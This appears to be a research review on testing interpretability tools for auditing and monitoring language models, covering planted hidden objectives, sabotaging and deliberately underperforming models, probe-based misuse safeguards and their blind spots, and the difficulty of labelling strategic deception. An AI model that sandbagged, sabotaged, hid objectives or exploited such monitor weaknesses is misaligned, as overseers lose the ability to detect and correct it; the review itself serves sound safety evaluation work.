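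This gain is in the agent's results, so it is stronger evidence than a static test would be, but three details make it less impressive. First, the researchers read a layer where earlier work had already found a latent for reward-model bias, and NLAs at a later layer never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the researchers rewrote the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the target's internals. They had good reason to, since the old rules undervalued it, but the change could only help agents with tools that provide such evidence. Third, the NLAs increased how often agents connected odd behaviors to the objective, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors they found.

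The NLA's intrinsic score is a poor guide to whether its text is true. As the score rose during training, the explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers, but the share of false statements about the text stayed roughly the same. An NLA normally starts by learning from plausible guesses that Claude writes about what an activation contains. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more extreme case, in which researchers replaced these guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The second model presumably needs only text that varies consistently with the activation, whether or not it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

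In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single small add-on that makes any copy report its own behaviour. On the AuditBench models, agents with the add-on succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues seem to have used the models from before the correction, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table above.

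Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with a copy of the reward-model target. With the add-on, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but they never mentioned trying to please reward models. The add-on would look successful if a test counted only disclosed behaviors, even though it was useless for finding their cause, so the two need separate scores.

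### How realistic planted behaviors are

A behavior that researchers plant in a few hours of extra training may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method affects how easily a behavior is found. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training until all the versions showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from the training method.

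The training method made a large difference. For most tools, the quirk was hardest or second hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is also the most realistic method. When they trained new models on the first models' answers, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the new models, compared with 41.1% in the originals. No method was consistently the easiest or hardest across quirks, tools and base models, so a tool's results on one kind of planted behavior are weak evidence about its results on another. The models had only about a billion parameters, and results could differ in larger ones. AuditBench does use four kinds of training, and its results varied greatly between them.

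Sometimes a planted behavior is easy to find because the model's output mentions it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Agents found the race biases most often and the age biases least often. Black-box audits succeeded more often when the model's output mentioned the bias more readily, with a Spearman correlation of 0.79.

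*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some described a different rule. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that estimate how strongly each fact affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. A white-box tool can therefore look useful in an audit only because nobody questioned the model properly.

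AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because every target has a planted behavior and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also tested models with no planted behavior. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but there were only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

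Shenoy and colleagues' add-on shows why false alarms matter. They applied it to two models that deliberately underperform and that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The add-on described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from those models, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that don't underperform deliberately. An auditor who saw a few such descriptions from one model could not tell whether it was deliberately underperforming.

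In the same study, models described two planted behaviors less often when the behaviors were older than the audit add-on. The rates were 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers planted the behavior after training the add-on, and 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. This is a problem for audits of real models, because auditors often have no earlier version without the fault to start from.

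### Behaviors that nobody planted

The most direct way to address this objection is to test tools on natural behaviors. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* with an automated procedure called CHIVE. It samples 30 answers from a model for each of many prompts, mostly taken from real conversations. An investigator agent picks out unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behavior becomes more or less common.

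For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not work as a maximum and a minimum. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the names had probably caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation oracles, an NLA and SAEs. A second agent, run by Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behavior. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it shifted the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was at most 15. The agent predicted no better with any of the three tools than it did from reading the conversation alone.

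This result also bears on whether a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 could close the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench. The tools still gave no benefit with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, or after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night improving the prompts and settings. Capable agents may still do better in open-ended audits, but here the tools' output seems to have been the limit. The output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior without connecting them. When an edit did change the behavior, the NLA explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

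Such tools can find a planted secret more easily than the cause of a natural behavior. If a model is hiding the word "moon", its activations may contain "moon" when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for the concept that doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behavior is often already in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out. Barez and colleagues consider how to make such tools useful to agents an open problem.

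The CHIVE test has limits. It gives the agent a behavior and a possible cause, so it measures whether tools help to check an idea but not whether they help someone think of it, which an audit also requires. It excludes steering and other changes to the model's internals because these would come close to running the experiment. Some of the edits' effects may also be impossible to predict by any method.

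NLAs might still be useful for suggesting ideas, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, an NLA's text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples of this kind, including this one, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four examples are too few to show whether NLAs suggest anything new, and guessing a cause afterwards is easier than acting on it during an audit. But the comparison takes little enough effort to include in every audit. Auditors could first ask a language model for possible causes, and then count how many of the tool's correct suggestions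 were missing from the model's list.

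## Monitoring as the test: detecting a condition in a running system

A monitor only has to detect a known problem, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, in each new input, whereas an auditor has to discover the problem. The monitor scores the input and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The system can then refuse the request or send it to a slower, more accurate check.

The most important measurements of a monitor are its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, its performance on data unlike its training data, and its running cost. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the monitor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

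### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones. The share of alerts that are right is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

or fewer than one in 100. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. AxBench uses the same measure for its detection score. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that combine a probe with features of the visible text. On one benchmark, such a monitor had an AUROC of 0.957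 but caught only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. On a benchmark of AI agents exposed to malicious instructions, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases at the same target false-alarm rate. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases and treats this test as too small, but a monitor with a detection rate above about 10% would be unlikely to miss all 38.

Probes for other conditions have similar problems. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports on probes that detect when a language model makes a mistake in calling a program. At a threshold that catches 90% of mistakes, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion.

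False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same task many times, as it might with an agent that takes many steps. If each of n independent checks has a false-alarm rate p, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task is 40% with ten checks and 64% with 20. Real checks on the same task tend to give correlated results, so the true figure is usually lower. Still, developers should measure false alarms per task if people have to review alerts per task.

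Confirming a low false-alarm rate also requires a lot of harmless data. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most α, a developer needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) independent harmless cases. That is 59 cases for a rate of 5%, but about 6,000 for 0.05%. The developer may have to repeat the test after each model update, because *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary updates changed a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed its AUROC.

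### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs improve monitoring, and the experiment contributed to the team's change of research strategy. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma-2-9B to detect prompts with harmful intent, using about 4,000 examples, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the task harder, the researchers added harmless requests about alarming text, such as a request to count its words.

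They compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that could use only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data and the SAE probes on unfamiliar data. A classifier limited to a few recognizable concepts should be less able to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts, but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

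When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts, which helps explain the loss.

The task was less suitable for the comparison than it seemed, because the baseline's AUROC of 0.999 left an SAE probe almost no room to do better. The SAEs had also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. Early in the project, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts was one for question marks, and the researchers realized that only the harmless prompts included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them too and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

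### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled and shifted data

SAEs might help more when the training data is poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this with the 113 datasets behind the sae-probes test. They imagined a developer who tries five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression (a standard way to train a linear probe), and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test score rose.

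With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would have fallen slightly. SAEs did no better in harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average improvement |
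| Label noise | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average advantage over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language | Often worse than logistic regression |

The researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression for label noise and shifted data, because the validation data would have misled the developer in those cases.

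One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE probe can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one latent did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own SAE probes read only the last token of a text and beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. When they let the SAE probes use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, as the Anthropic researchers had, the share rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins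 had come from a weak baseline.

SAEs did help find errors in the data. On a set of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent disagreed with many labels. Three language models voting together judged about 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong. However, logistic regression pointed to the same problem. The latent was much better than logistic regression on the mislabeled sentences, but the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labeled ones.

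### What a loss to a simple probe means

Marks argued that the Google DeepMind results revealed little about how well SAEs work. Even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalize to unfamiliar data much better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

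Nanda replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons the team had changed its mind. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, their known faults were accumulating, and their few successes were mostly in niche or contrived settings. He would have been content if the SAE probes had come close to the linear probe. But the gap was large, which suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no distinct concept of harmful intent.

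The two readings depend on different assumptions. Marks's argument holds only if even a perfect dictionary would give a sparse probe little or no advantage. Researchers could test this by training a sparse probe on the true concepts in artificial data, or in a small model whose concepts they know. If that probe did no better than a linear probe on unfamiliar data, sparse probing would be a poor way to judge SAEs. Nanda's argument holds only if a good SAE would represent harmful intent with a few latents. If harmful intent is a mixture of hundreds of concepts, a sparse probe should do worse than a linear probe even with a perfect dictionary.

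The probe trained on reconstructions avoids this disagreement, because it isn't limited to a few latents. For a linear probe with weights w, the score on a reconstruction is

w·x̂ = w·(Dh + c) = (Dᵀw)·h + w·c,

so a probe that can use every latent can copy any linear probe on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction were perfect, it could also copy any linear probe on the original activation. The loss of 0.048 must therefore come mostly from errors in the reconstruction, and it counts against these SAEs even if Marks is right about sparse probes.

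Nanda's case also depends on how independent the failures are. The two probing studies share two researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, and their main experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer of closely related versions of Gemma-2-9B. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model, and the AxBench results on steering come from another group. The evidence therefore isn't all from one source, but it includes fewer separate failures than the number of papers suggests.

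Marks thinks that a win by a simple method should often lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of SAEs. If ordinary text search finds a model's hidden objective, the task was easier than researchers thought, and no interpretability tool was needed. If the winner is an interpretability method, the result mostly favors one such tool over another. So whether the linear probe's win counts against the field or only against SAEs depends on whether the probe is an interpretability tool.

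Marks would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use, as in SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a similar test with a language model in place of people. The model ranked eight latents by relevance to the task, and the researchers dropped the least relevant ones. On two of three shifted datasets, the best AUROC rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen when the data changed.

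Another objection, from a commenter in the same discussion, was that the experiment used a human definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that represented the model's concept correctly would then score worse. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse. That would be a fairer test of a tool for understanding models. But a company that has to block harmful requests needs to detect what humans define as harmful, and the linear probe did that better.

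### Probes in deployed safeguards

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both put probes into use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. Very long prompts were the hardest to handle. The table compares three probes, trained only on shorter prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the same requests.

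| Monitor | False alarms: ordinary coding requests | False alarms: harmless security questions | False alarms: very long prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Probe that keeps the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
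| Probe that keeps the highest-scoring ten-token stretch | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging a probe's scores over hundreds of thousands of tokens hides a short harmful passage, while a probe that reacts to single tokens will flag something in almost any long text. Averaging over ten tokens at a time avoids both problems. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources.

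Kramár and colleagues combined each monitor's errors on these and four other test sets into one number, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. This combined error was 2.64% for the ten-token probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 given in the paper. With a weight of 5, they would be about 4.2% and 3.1%. Kramár and colleagues also state that one of their probes outperformed every language model, but in their main results both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower errors than any probe.

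The probes' main advantage is their low cost. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in error is within the uncertainty. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alerts per million ordinary requests, which would be too many for refusing requests outright but is few enough for choosing which requests to check again.

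Anthropic's system works in a similar way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude as it answers. The system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier built from a small Claude model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%. The paper compares it with three systems that don't use probes:

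| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the computing needed for a two-stage system by a factor of eight, but refusals were slightly more common with it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the full system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests. The 87% is relative to a rate of 0.38% from an earlier paper, not the 0.073% in the table. The new system's 0.05% refusal rate also includes any harmful requests it correctly refused, because nobody labeled all of the traffic.

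Even this low rate would mean many false alerts. At 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 alerts. If 100 of those requests were harmful and the system caught 90, 18% of its alerts would be right, about 20 times the share in the earlier example.

The evidence that the probe made the system harder to defeat is weaker. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system without a probe. One failure is too few to establish a difference. In tests on recorded attacks, however, the probe and the small external classifier together did much better than either alone. Their errors overlapped less than those of two external classifiers, so a probe may be worth adding even where cost doesn't matter.

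Developers have since extended this kind of monitoring to other risks. Cyber Security News reports that Anthropic introduced six probes for cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the safeguards for the later Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because it is a share of whole sessions and covers other topics.

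### Deception, where the labels are missing

Cybersecurity experts can read a request and decide whether it asks for help with an attack. Deception is harder to label, because it depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have the examples they need to test a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

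A false or misleading answer may be only a learned reaction. A dog that whines at the door when it wants to play misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The same uncertainty applies to a model that researchers trained to summarize loan applications. They rewarded it for favoring some nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly.

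A model may also be playing a part. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there was a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, but also described its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. MASK would label the answer dishonest. When asked directly, most of the models tested rated MASK's prompts as much less plausible than instructions from real products.

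Instructions can change what a model appears to believe. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. A benchmark might count these answers as lies, but they may have been honest and based on false information.

Wrong labels can make the better of two detectors look worse. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labeled deceptive, but 40 of them are role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 60, so its measured detection rate would be 60%. A detector that reacts to any false statement, including those in role-play, would flag all 100 and get a rate of 100%.

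Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could label an answer deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This gives clear labels for current models, but a detector tested this way might recognize only deception that the model has put into words. Training models to deceive leaves the same questions about belief and motive. Detectors trained on simple cases might work on complex ones, but confirming this would also take labeled examples of complex deception.

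This limits how useful monitoring is as a test of interpretability. Researchers can measure error rates well for conditions that people can recognize from text, but simple baselines also detect those well. Reading a model's internals could help most with detecting deception, but researchers can't yet calculate a trustworthy detection rate for it.

### Whether a probe tests interpretability

The work on Gemini supports Marks's view that a probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability tool. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one about as good as the researchers' own. The search improved the monitor without anyone learning more about how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

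Gao points out that a model's activations can't contain more information about a request than all the text the model has read, because the model computes them from that text. In principle, a good enough classifier that reads the same text could always match the probe. But a probe can cost less or give good results from fewer examples. Developers can measure these advantages by comparing the probe with a text classifier that has the same training data and budget.

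Monitoring can test interpretability if the tool has to improve the monitor through something a person learns from it. For example, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same flawed training data, let only one group use an SAE, and compare how well each group's probe works on unfamiliar prompts. They could also ask both groups to predict where a finished probe will fail. An engineer who saw that the "living room" latent was active only on English text could have predicted that it would fail on French. The group without the SAE should be allowed to read the data and the texts that an ordinary probe scores highest, because Kantamneni and colleagues also found errors in their datasets that way.
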